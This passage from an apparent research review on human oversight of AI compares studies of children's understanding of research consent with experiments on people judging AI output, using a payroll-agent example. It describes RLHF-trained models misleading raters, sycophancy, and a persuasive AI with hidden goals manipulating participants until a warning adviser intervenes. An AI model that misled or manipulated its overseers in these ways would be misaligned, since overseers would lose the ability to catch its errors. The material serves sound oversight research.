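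She would probably do well on questions about the overtime figures and badly on a question about what else the code might do. That result would support dividing the approval between her and a programmer. She should keep the power to stop a change even if she fails the test, for the same reason that a child needs less understanding to refuse research than to agree to it.

The company would have to choose the pass mark, and it should say how many wrong approvals it will accept. It could also give the test to whoever would decide in the officer's place. In Koelch and colleagues' study, parents misunderstood some of the same things as their sons, and a manager who can't read code either would be no improvement. Elsa's story suggests also testing the officer under realistic conditions, because the officer may be careful when she has time and approve anything an hour before wages go out. When a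 new version of the agent starts proposing more complicated changes, her old result may no longer apply.

Neither the agent nor the manager who wants the change installed should write, give or score the test. The agent could learn which explanations help the officer pass, and a test made from its own summaries would miss whatever they leave out. Above all, nobody should score her by how often she agrees with the agent, or order a new test because she has just rejected something. Otherwise she would have authority only when she agreed, like the girl whose doctors think she is competent only when she says yes.

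## Trials of ways to explain a study to children

The Dutch pilot study suggested that a child's capacity depends partly on how well adults explain things. If so, a better explanation could let her take a larger part in the decision. Researchers have tested this by explaining studies in different ways to different groups of children and then asking what they understood. They have tried plainer forms, comics, videos, quizzes and talking to parents in a separate room. Some of these seem to help, but usually not by much, and the evidence is limited.

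### Nineteen studies and their weaknesses

Soll, Guraiib and colleagues (2020), in *Improving assent in health research*, searched eleven databases for studies that tried to improve children's understanding of research and measured the result. They found 19, with 2,805 participants in seven countries. Ten were randomised trials, which matters because the keener children might otherwise end up with the new form and make it look better than it is.

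Soll and colleagues had hoped to recommend particular methods but decided that they couldn't. Six of the ten randomised trials didn't clearly report how researchers had assigned children to groups. Only two of the 19 studies were reported to have assessors who didn't know which explanation each child had received. Five studies had no comparison group, six reported their results incompletely, and two had fewer than five participants, including one with just two three-year-olds. Twelve used an imaginary or simulated study that the children would never join.

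An earlier review, *Research Information for Minors* (Grootens-Wiegers, De Vries and Van den Broek, 2015), noted another problem: nobody had repeated any of the apparently successful experiments. A format that does well in a single trial may have done so by chance.

Scores from different trials are also hard to compare. In *Development and evaluation of an augmented reality education program for pediatric research*, interviewers asked children about eight topics and scored each answer zero, one for partial understanding, or two for complete understanding. Other researchers used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. A child who guesses at true-or-false questions will get about half right. A score of 50 percent in an interview may therefore represent more understanding than 60 percent on a quiz, so the useful comparison is between groups that took the same test.

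### Clearer forms and videos

Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues cite one analysis that found standard forms for children about as hard to read as academic journals. But a team that wrote its materials with children's help got them down to the reading level of an American fourth-grader, who is nine or ten.

In a 2007 trial included in Soll and colleagues' review, Tait, Voepel-Lewis and Malviya told 190 hospital patients aged 7 to 17 about an imaginary study of nausea after surgery. Half read a standard form, and the others read a version with simpler text, larger type, bullet points and pictures. Both groups also heard a spoken explanation. The average score on a test of understanding was 60.4 percent with the standard form and 68.5 percent with the clearer one. The test covered eight topics, so the improvement was equivalent to about two-thirds of a topic. Younger children improved the most.

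Murphy and colleagues got a similar result the same year with 187 young people aged 15 to 19 who were at risk of HIV. They reorganised and shortened the form for an imaginary vaccine study and added illustrations, and the average score rose from 71.7 to 80.5 percent. Because they changed the text and added the pictures at the same time, nobody can tell which helped.

Lally and colleagues kept the form unchanged but added a page to it. Their 120 participants, aged 16 to 19, scored 72.1 percent on average with the form alone, 78.6 percent with an extra page of facts, and 80.2 percent with a page that stated common misconceptions and corrected them. The misconceptions page improved their understanding of side effects and random assignment, but made no significant difference on topics it didn't cover. People seem to learn what an explanation emphasizes, so the choice of topics is important.

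Trials of multimedia had mixed results. O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood (2011) gave 170 children aged 11 to 14, along with their parents, information about having a bone scan and an ultrasound. One group got the usual document, and the other got the same text on slides with a voice-over and links to videos. The children's average score was 44 percent with the document and 51.2 percent with the slides. According to Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues, all the children understood that they could withdraw, but more than 70 percent still didn't understand the risks. With the same improvement in the asthma study, the ten-year-old girl might well still not understand the new drug's risks.

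The largest gain from a new format came from an iPad program that Tait and colleagues tested in 2015 on 135 children aged 10 to 17. It raised the average score from 49.2 to 64.7 percent. This was one of the better-run trials, with a clear method of randomisation and assessors who didn't know which version each child had used. The program also gave the children exercises and corrected their mistakes, so practice may have helped them more than the pictures and sound did.

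Children had trouble understanding random assignment and probability in several formats. Tait and colleagues tried out an earlier program with animated characters on four children, none of whom could explain randomisation before or after using it. Ulph and colleagues had more success with probability on its own. They asked 106 schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 to pick the most likely option in a game with cups. The children scored 90 percent when they saw the chances as pie charts, 79 percent with percentages and 64 percent with phrases like "1 in 100". This is good evidence for using pie charts, though picking the most likely option is very different from judging whether a risk is worth taking.

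### What happens in a real trial, and weeks later

Most of these children answered questions right after reading about something that would never happen to them. A child about to join a real study may pay more attention, or may be too worried to take much in. Dorn and colleagues interviewed 44 patients aged 7 to 20 and found that how much control patients felt they had, alone or together with their anxiety, best predicted how much they knew about the research or treatment. Chappuy and colleagues interviewed 29 children with cancer or HIV who had recently joined trials. Those recruited more than a week after diagnosis got 46 percent of the answers right, compared with 20.8 percent for those recruited sooner. Waiting may have helped, but the children came from different trials, and those recruited sooner may have been more seriously ill.

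*Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information* (Blake, Antal and colleagues, 2023) tested a video with families of 12- to 17-year-olds joining one of two real asthma trials. In one trial, a staff member went through the documents with them in person, including a 13-page form for the parent and a two-page form for the adolescent. In the other, families watched the video at home, in five short sections, each with multiple-choice questions. They received it four days before the researchers tested them, so they could watch it more than once. Everyone answered 17 open questions when they enrolled and again 20 weeks later.

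Scores could range from 17, for getting everything wrong, to 51. At enrolment the parents averaged about 43 with either method, roughly three-quarters of the way up the scale. Twenty weeks later, those who had watched the video still averaged 43.3, while the others had dropped to 41.1. The adolescents averaged 41.1 at enrolment with the video and 42.3 without it. Blake and colleagues had planned to call the video no worse than the usual method if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 2.4 points. They couldn't do this for the adolescents at enrolment, because the data were compatible with a disadvantage of about four points. By 20 weeks the two groups of adolescents had almost the same average, but the data still didn't quite rule out a disadvantage of more than 2.4 points.

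The parents' better memory is important because someone who forgets what she agreed to can't easily tell when she should withdraw, but the video may not have caused it. The researchers meant to assign families at random but had to stop doing so when one trial filled up early, which left 25 families in the conventional group and 54 in the video group. The conventional trial also involved 12 visits over 56 weeks, while the one with the video involved six visits, four of them online, over a much shorter period, so it may simply have been easier to remember.

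Blake and colleagues also point out that in the trials by O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood and by Tait's group in 2015, nobody went through the paper version with the families before the test. The trials therefore compared multimedia with a document that people read alone. A video may add much less when a trained person explains the document and answers questions.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

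Adcock and colleagues gave 217 schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 a two-page standard form and a 16-page illustrated booklet, three days apart. Most said they understood the booklet better, but the children scored 71.8 percent on it and 78.5 percent on the standard form. The trial shows that the document most children say they understand better can be the one on which they score lower. It doesn't show that pictures confuse children, because the two documents described different studies, one about blood pressure and the other about acid reflux, and the booklet may have had the harder subject.

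The reviews disagree about which form led to more perfect scores in this trial. Soll and colleagues report 34.7 percent for the booklet and 22.1 percent for the standard form, while Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues report the reverse. The second version fits the averages better.

Barnett and colleagues explained randomised trials to 374 children aged 9 to 11 in ordinary paragraphs, in questions and answers, or as a story. Soll and colleagues report that the paragraphs produced the best average score, 70.4 percent, followed by the questions and answers with 66.9 percent and the story with 64.2 percent. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues instead report that children understood the story best. Both could be right, because the story group had the most children who got every question on a topic correct. A story might work very well for some children and leave others completely confused. Barnett's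 team gave no statistical comparison of the averages, so those differences could also be due to chance.

Of the children who read the story, 58 percent said they would join the imaginary study, compared with 71 or 72 percent in the other groups. A researcher who needed volunteers might see this as a failure, but it would be a good sign if the story made it clearer to children that they were free to refuse. We can't tell from the trial whether it did, which is a reason not to judge an explanation by how many people say yes after it.

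*Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent* (Afolabi, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found a slight preference for video among older participants and no difference in overall understanding. The researchers randomly assigned 435 people aged 13 to 24 to read about an imaginary study on giving up vaping or to watch a 90-second TikTok-style video about it. The video group averaged 8.84 correct answers out of 11 and the readers 8.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the video group, 83.2 percent were satisfied with the consent process overall, compared with 76.3 percent of the readers. The groups didn't differ on the other two satisfaction questions or in how willing they were to join the study.

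The two groups had similar totals but differed on some questions. People who had watched the video were more likely to recognise that they might lose some privacy or feel uncomfortable, while readers were more likely to know when they would have to complete surveys. Only slightly more than half of each group knew that the researchers would assign them to a programme at random, though Afolabi and colleagues think this was partly because of how the question was worded.

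Children can also like a version that does help them. Most of the children in Tait's 2007 and 2015 trials preferred the new format and did better with it. But measuring only whether children like a version is a mistake. For *A didactic approach to presenting verbal and visual information to children* (2018), Massetti, Crocetta and colleagues made a comic about a study of computer games and asked 20 children aged 7 to 12 whether they had understood it. Sixteen gave the text one of the top two ratings, and all 20 did so for the pictures. Massetti and colleagues believed that the comic had improved the children's comprehension, but they hadn't tested their understanding or compared the comic with anything else. Weisleder nevertheless recommends the comic as the best of the methods he reviewed for children as young as seven.

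### People who think they have understood

Researchers sometimes just ask children how much they understood, but children can misjudge this. In Tait's 2007 trial, the children overestimated their understanding, whichever form they read. In O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood's trial, both children and parents did. Soll and colleagues write that "all" the participants overestimated themselves, but this probably refers to the average in each group, since it is hard to believe of every person. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues describe the same pattern among 102 children whom Tait and colleagues interviewed in 2003, after the children had agreed to take part in real anaesthesia research.

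This evidence is fairly strong for this field, since it comes from more than one research team and from both real and imaginary studies. The clearer formats raised the scores but didn't eliminate the overconfidence. One likely reason is that people can't easily notice what they have missed. The girl with asthma may understand everything about the visits and the needles and think she understands the trial, without realising that chance will decide whether she gets the new drug. Her parents may not notice either, so asking them whether she has understood isn't a reliable check.

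Test questions can also make children seem to understand less than they do. Hurley and Underwood questioned 178 children aged 8 to 12 who had taken part in a psychology study. Most didn't understand the word "confidentiality" well, but most could explain who would find out what they had done in the study. It is better to ask children what will happen, and let them answer in their own words, than to ask them what a term means.

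### Requiring the right answers

Some researchers put questions into the explanation. The most striking result in Soll and colleagues' review comes from a 2016 trial by Friedman and colleagues, who invited 568 gay and bisexual boys aged 14 to 17 to take part in a real online survey about how they behaved on the internet. One group read the study information and went straight to the survey. A second group had to answer two questions about the information correctly before continuing, and a third had to answer seven. After the survey, the boys took a test on the risks and on their right to refuse. Those who had only read the information scored 63 percent on average, compared with 92.5 percent for those who had to answer two questions and 93 percent for those who had to answer seven.

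Thirty points is a far larger gain than any from simpler text or pictures, but the figure is probably inflated. The final test reused the questions from the assent process, so the boys may have remembered the answers without understanding much more about the study. Fewer boys also completed the assent process when it included questions. If those who gave up were the ones who understood least, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything, and this could explain some of the improvement.

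It would also help to know why they left, because a low completion rate can have more than one cause. Some may have found the questions annoying. Others may have understood the risks for the first time and decided against taking part, which would mean the questions worked.

A 2015 trial by D. R. Blake and colleagues suggests a more modest effect. They told 120 adolescents aged 15 to 17 about an imaginary HIV vaccine trial. The average score was 74.8 percent with a paper form, 81.8 percent when the form included questions, and 78.1 percent with a web version that had questions, videos and pictures. The differences weren't statistically significant, though the effect of the questions was close. In an older experiment with 177 children aged 7 to 12, Abramovitch and colleagues found that asking questions along the way improved understanding of a study's purpose and its good points but not of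 its bad points. Anyone who relies on questions to protect children should check that the questions improve understanding of the risks.

Researchers can also check understanding without turning away those who answer wrongly. The trial protocol *Youth-Centered Mobile Intervention (Next4You) to Promote Healthy Relationships and Sexual Wellness* includes three multiple-choice questions, and a young person who gets one wrong sees a message correcting the mistake. She can then agree, decline or ask to speak to someone first. This seems fairer than making her guess until she answers correctly, though researchers can be less sure that she has understood the correction.

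Teach-back goes further, because the person has to explain the study without answers to choose from. Blake and colleagues came close to it in the asthma trials. Their questions all began with "Please tell me", and before asking for signatures, staff went over anything a family seemed not to have understood. Both groups had this conversation, so the results don't show how much it helped, but it may be one reason both did reasonably well.

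Comprehension checks may be rare in some fields. *Missing assent*, a review of HIV research involving males under 18 who have sex with men, found comprehension questions in the consent process of only one of 65 studies.

### Talking to parents and adolescents separately

A child may also understand less, or say less, because her parents are there. In *When Kids Can Assent To Trial Participation, It Gets Complicated* (Clinical Research News, 2022), a young woman named Gibbs, who joined her first study at 15, said she wished her parents hadn't been in the room, because she had wanted to please them. Wendler worried in the same article that some children might answer differently if their parents weren't listening.

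Annett, Brody and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized study of a method for optimizing adolescent assent*, randomly assigned 64 pairs of adolescents and parents to hear about a real asthma trial together or in separate rooms. They expected separation to make the adolescents better informed and more willing to join, but it did not affect their willingness. Older adolescents and their parents knew more about the risks and benefits when they heard about the trial separately, but younger adolescents and their parents did not.

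Later accounts of this trial differ on who benefited. Soll and colleagues also limit the benefit to older adolescents and put the dividing line at about 15. Weisleder gives no age limit and writes that minors given the information without their parents recalled it better. That is too broad, because Annett and colleagues' abstract reports an improvement only for the older group, and only on risks and benefits. Weisleder adds that the separated adolescents asked more questions and were more engaged, but asking more questions evidently didn't improve the younger ones' scores.

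Annett and colleagues suggest that when parents and older adolescents sit together, a "diffusion of responsibility" may lead each to pay less attention to the risks because the other is there. This would explain why the parents also did better alone, but other explanations are possible and the trial was small. The result gives little reason to expect that the ten-year-old girl would understand more without her parents. Alone, she might still admit to a fear that she would hide in front of them, which a test of her knowledge wouldn't detect. The finding about willingness is also an average, so somebody like Gibbs might still have decided differently alone.

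### Explaining the payroll change

These trials involved young people and their parents, so applying them to the finance officer is an inference, and adults may respond differently when judging an AI's work. Still, the company should expect a shorter summary or a friendlier layout to help a little at most, and it shouldn't rely on her word that the summary was clear. Before each approval, it could ask her a question like the earlier one about an employee who goes part-time on the 15th, changing the details each time so that she can't reuse her last answer. If she often gives up at this point, the company should find out whether the questions are a nuisance or have made her notice a problem. Where two people must approve a change, each should hear about the risks separately, because either may otherwise assume that the other has checked them. The company could also compare styles of explanation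 using test cases with planted mistakes, and keep the one that helps her catch the most mistakes, even if she then approves fewer changes.

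## Experiments with people who judge AI answers

Nobody can mark a child's decision to join the asthma trial as right or wrong, so researchers test what she has understood instead. Researchers who study AI oversight can measure the decision itself, because they already know which of the AI's answers are right. They show people these answers with different explanations and count how often people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

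### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the most useful of these experiments because it tried many kinds of help on the same task. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, each already labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people online to check the sentences, selecting them for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. The AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time.

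The AI checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded any badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. For example, if 30 of 50 runs rated a sentence accurate, the checker's confidence was 60 percent. The checker was right more often when its confidence was higher.

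They then accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and used the majority verdict of several people for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent, a modest gain of about 30 correct sentences. If the people had checked every sentence, their majority verdicts would have been right only 80.6 percent of the time.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes the threshold look a little better than it is. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. A more serious limitation is that the method works only if the AI's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, because nobody looks at the cases where it is confidently wrong.

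One inference is that the payroll agent could calculate each affected employee's new pay several times independently and send the finance officer the cases where the results differed. She would still miss any mistake the agent made every time, such as misreading the overtime rules.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They tried nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and had another group work unaided. Unaided individuals were right 69.3 percent of the time. The only help that produced a statistically significant improvement, to 73.3 percent, was the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

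The reason becomes clearer when the sentences the AI got right are separated from the ones it got wrong. When the AI was right, people who saw the quotations scored 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent unaided. When it was wrong, the quotations did no detectable harm. People scored 64.0 percent with them and 61.5 percent unaided, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quotations may be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because an AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

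People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better on the sentences the AI got right, scoring 86 percent. But on the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. This is over-reliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out, so there was no significant improvement overall.

Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance, although the score for these sentences was never above 62 percent. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and score without the reasoning. This happened despite warnings in several places on the screens that the AI's information could be misleading.

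Jain and colleagues repeated the condition in which people saw only the evidence, this time with 264 participants, to get majority verdicts. The majority was right on 84.5 percent of the doubtful sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 percent. However, people who had taken part before could join this round, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the result.

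### Help that stopped helping

A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided individuals from the same pool averaged 82.7 percent on the whole set, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them significantly less accurate than unaided people.

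Sending the doubtful cases to people still worked, reaching 90.3 percent without AI assistance. This result isn't directly comparable to the earlier 91.3 percent, because the rounds collected different numbers of ratings per sentence. But it makes it unclear how much of the earlier gain came from the evidence and how much from experience.

If payroll officers change in the same way, an approval screen that a company tests only on new staff could eventually make experienced staff worse at their jobs. The company would have to repeat the test with planted mistakes from time to time, including a version of the screen without the agent's verdict.

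### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also studied fact-checking, but always showed people the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants each considered eight claims, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence score. Everyone could open two short documents that the AI had used. They then had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

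People used the AI's verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. But 83 percent of the group without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent of the two groups with one. Some people seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

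Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence let people judge the AI well whichever explanation they received. That may be true, but everyone had access, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without it. The researchers also left out the names of the sources. Some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, and a payroll agent could easily fill its evidence with numbers.

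People who search for evidence themselves don't necessarily correct a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was, then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always; it was right on 75 percent of the questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.

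On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that any page supporting part of the AI's argument may have made people more confident in its conclusion.

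The freelancers averaged 74 percent accuracy, or 73 percent among those who also received a list of questions the AI suggested researching. They could have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer without doing any research. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers averaged 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 who did. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, but their scores raise the possibility that seeing the AI's answers made some people less accurate.

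These findings seem to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, in which evidence helped people. One likely explanation is that the people it helped saw quotations without a verdict, while the freelancers already had an answer in mind when they began their research. The subjects were also harder, and people's own guesses were only slightly better than chance. No experiment here varied only the order of answer and evidence, so this explanation still needs testing.

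A common suggestion is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, and Jain and colleagues cite work in which this reduced over-reliance. But the freelancers did give their own estimates first, so committing to an answer may help only when people have some basis for it. The finance officer could usefully work out one employee's overtime before seeing the agent's figure, but guessing whether the code is sound would help very little.

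In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an older AI model before answering. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a simple form of debate. Reading the arguments didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on questions the model had got wrong. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be repeated. In the Google DeepMind study, opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed people, who may have ignored the large amount of text.

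In 72 cases, people in the questioning experiment reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Follow-up questions can therefore help people check an answer, though they would help less if the system were wrong but consistent.

### Judging better or just accepting more

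An explanation can make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates people's willingness to accept an answer from their ability to tell whether it is right.

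Let H be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d', measures how well she tells correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how much convincing she needs. It is zero if she is as likely to reject a correct answer as to accept a wrong one, and negative if she leans towards accepting.

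Suppose the finance officer reviews some changes with a short summary and others with a long, polished one, with these invented results:

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes accepted (H) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Wrong changes accepted (F) | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.49 |

With the short summary, z(H) is 0.994 and z(F) is −0.994, so d' is 1.99 and c is 0. With the long one, z(H) is 1.476 and z(F) is −0.496, so d' is 1.97 and c is −0.49. She is no better at telling good changes from bad ones with the long summary, but she accepts more of both.

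Her accuracy could hide this. If 80 of every 100 changes are correct, she makes the right decision about 84 times with the short summary and 88 times with the long one, but the number of wrong changes that go live doubles from about three to about six. If the company looked only at her accuracy, it might conclude that the long summary had made her a better judge. The long summary would be worth having only if a wrong change did less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

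Warren and colleagues' averages give a d' of about 1 in each of their three groups. This calculation is rough, because choosing to do more research isn't quite the same as rejecting an answer, but it gives no sign that either type of explanation made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used signal detection theory to study how a record of an AI assistant's procedure affects a judge of its answers. The judges were five language models, not people. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The customer reviews it saw always contained enough information to reveal a mistake. Some recommendations came with no record of how the assistant had chosen them. Others came with a short record or a detailed one, and the fullest version also included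 a claim that the assistant had double-checked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that was the requirement the restaurant failed to meet.

The judges caught at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, but the records made them reject more of the correct ones. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant, the judges rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations with no record and 60 percent with a detailed one. In the terms used above, H fell from 0.61 to 0.40 and c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, while d' changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66 or 2.68 at the two most detailed levels. (Chen and colleagues count rejecting an error as a hit, so their values of c have the opposite sign.) The threshold moved in the opposite direction from the finance officer's in the invented example.

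Labelling each review with the restaurant's name reduced the worst model's rejections of correct recommendations from 96 to 65 percent when it had the fullest record. The records barely affected two of the five models, both versions of Claude. The worst model was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so people could not have used its confidence to spot its errors.

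The experiment suggests that if the company uses another AI to review the agent's code, it should test that AI on changes known to be good as well as bad, because a reviewer that rejects most good changes would send them back to the people whose work it was supposed to reduce. The experiment doesn't show that people would react the same way, and it doesn't rule out that a detailed record could hide a mistake the evidence didn't reveal.

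### Models trained on people's approval

Jain and colleagues worried that human feedback may reward whatever looks good. This could happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model to produce answers people would rate highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training for human approval, with automatic stand-ins for the human ratings used in training. People had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge each program. In one version of the story task, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, and correctness again improved little. Some of the trained model's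 programs passed the tests evaluators designed but were still partly wrong.

This is now much weaker evidence of what ordinary training does, though researchers often cited it for that. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the stories very short. In roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model didn't receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The automatic rater wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but not for being correct.

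Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and re-ran the training for one version of the story task with a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the human study, the other version of the story task or the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. The original finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those models still stands, but it doesn't show that a model with enough information would learn to mislead people in the same way.

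Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information by design, because real raters don't have time to read everything either. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper hadn't mentioned this. Both sides may have a point in the payroll case. An officer who can't read code is in much the same position as a rater who hasn't seen the story, so it would be safer to train an agent only on her judgement of overtime figures, which she can check.

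Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and other evidence supports it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

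### An adviser on the listener's side

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave adults talking to a persuasive AI something like the independent advocate that American rules require for some children in state care. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which business strategy to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the weaker job candidate.

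Half of the participants also had an adviser, a second AI that followed the conversation. It could send them private warnings but couldn't block or change anything. The persuasive AI achieved its target decision 65.4 percent of the time without the adviser and 30.4 percent of the time with it. The reduction was statistically significant for every decision except hiring, where it was smallest.

The adviser also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring decision, it sometimes flagged a fair discussion of two candidates as manipulation. In the investment decision, it flagged an honest recommendation of the fund with the best expected return as suspicious. When the adviser questioned a justified request for access to a folder, people often offered specific files instead, which seems a sensible compromise.

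The adviser was a weaker model than the persuader. In simulations where AI models played all the parts, the persuader succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without an adviser, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as itself. This is encouraging for people supervising an AI more capable than any adviser they trust. But pressure in a conversation may be much easier to spot than an error in several hundred lines of code, and an agent that was honestly mistaken about overtime might give the adviser nothing to notice.

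It is also unclear why the adviser worked. Its presence alone may have made people more wary, or the content of its warnings may have mattered. In the simulations, instructing the AI decision-maker to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the advisers. But general warnings didn't prevent over-reliance among the people in the Google DeepMind study, so a specific warning at the right moment may be more useful to a person. For example, the finance officer might get a message saying that the agent has described the tests it passed but not which cases they covered.

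### Teaching the overseer

A company could try to make the overseer more capable instead of changing the explanation or adding an adviser. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in chess with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by learning only from games against itself. They extracted chess concepts from the program, including some that appeared to go beyond what human players knew. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions.

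This result should encourage anyone worried about Conitzer's ants, because it shows that some people can learn ideas from a machine much stronger than they are. But the four players were among the best in the world, and a beginner might have learned nothing from the same positions. Finding the move AlphaZero would play is also different from noticing when it is wrong, which is what an overseer needs to do.

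Unaided raters in the Google DeepMind study improved by more than seven points between the first and last rounds, which is a more ordinary reason for hope. Jain and colleagues suggest building AI assistance that teaches raters as they work. The payroll officer, for example, could review old changes that turned out to be wrong and learn which employees they affected and what would have revealed the mistakes. Even if she never learns to read the code, she could learn to ask whether the agent had tested it on someone who changed their hours twice in the same month.

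## Formal models and training for answers a weaker party can check

The finance officer may never learn to read the agent's code, but people often accept answers they couldn't have found themselves if they can check them. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. If the agent could give her something similarly easy to check, she could rely on its work without fully understanding it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test the claims of someone much more capable. More recently, AI researchers have tried to train models to produce answers that such a checker can judge.

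### Convincing someone who can't see the difference

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two pens that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She shows him the pens, one in each hand, then puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. When she brings them out, he has to say whether she did. He will always be right if the pens are different colours, but if they are the same, he can only guess and will be wrong half the time.

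This is a simple interactive proof. The friend is the prover, who makes a claim, and the woman is the verifier, who tests it. A good procedure has two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim will convince the verifier. Soundness means that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. The woman doesn't have to trust her friend or see colours, but she must hide her hands properly. She learns only that he can tell the pens apart, not which one is red.

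If the pens are the same, he has a one in two chance of passing one test, one in four of passing two, and one in 1,024 of passing ten. The officer could hope for similar odds when she asks about the new payroll code. If each question has an even chance of exposing a mistake, the chance that ten independent questions all fail to expose it is one in 1,024.

But this assumes that her questions can reach every mistake. Suppose that none of them can reach 5 percent of the mistakes, such as those in code that runs only at the end of the tax year. With ten questions, she would then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,024, or about 5.1 percent of mistakes. With a hundred, she would still miss 5 percent. After the first few questions, she would gain more from finding a new kind of question than from asking more of the same kind.

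### When the checker makes mistakes too

In the classical theory, the verifier carries out every check perfectly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out which guarantees still hold when the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their procedure, the claim stays fixed while the person asks the AI for details and checks them. She rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

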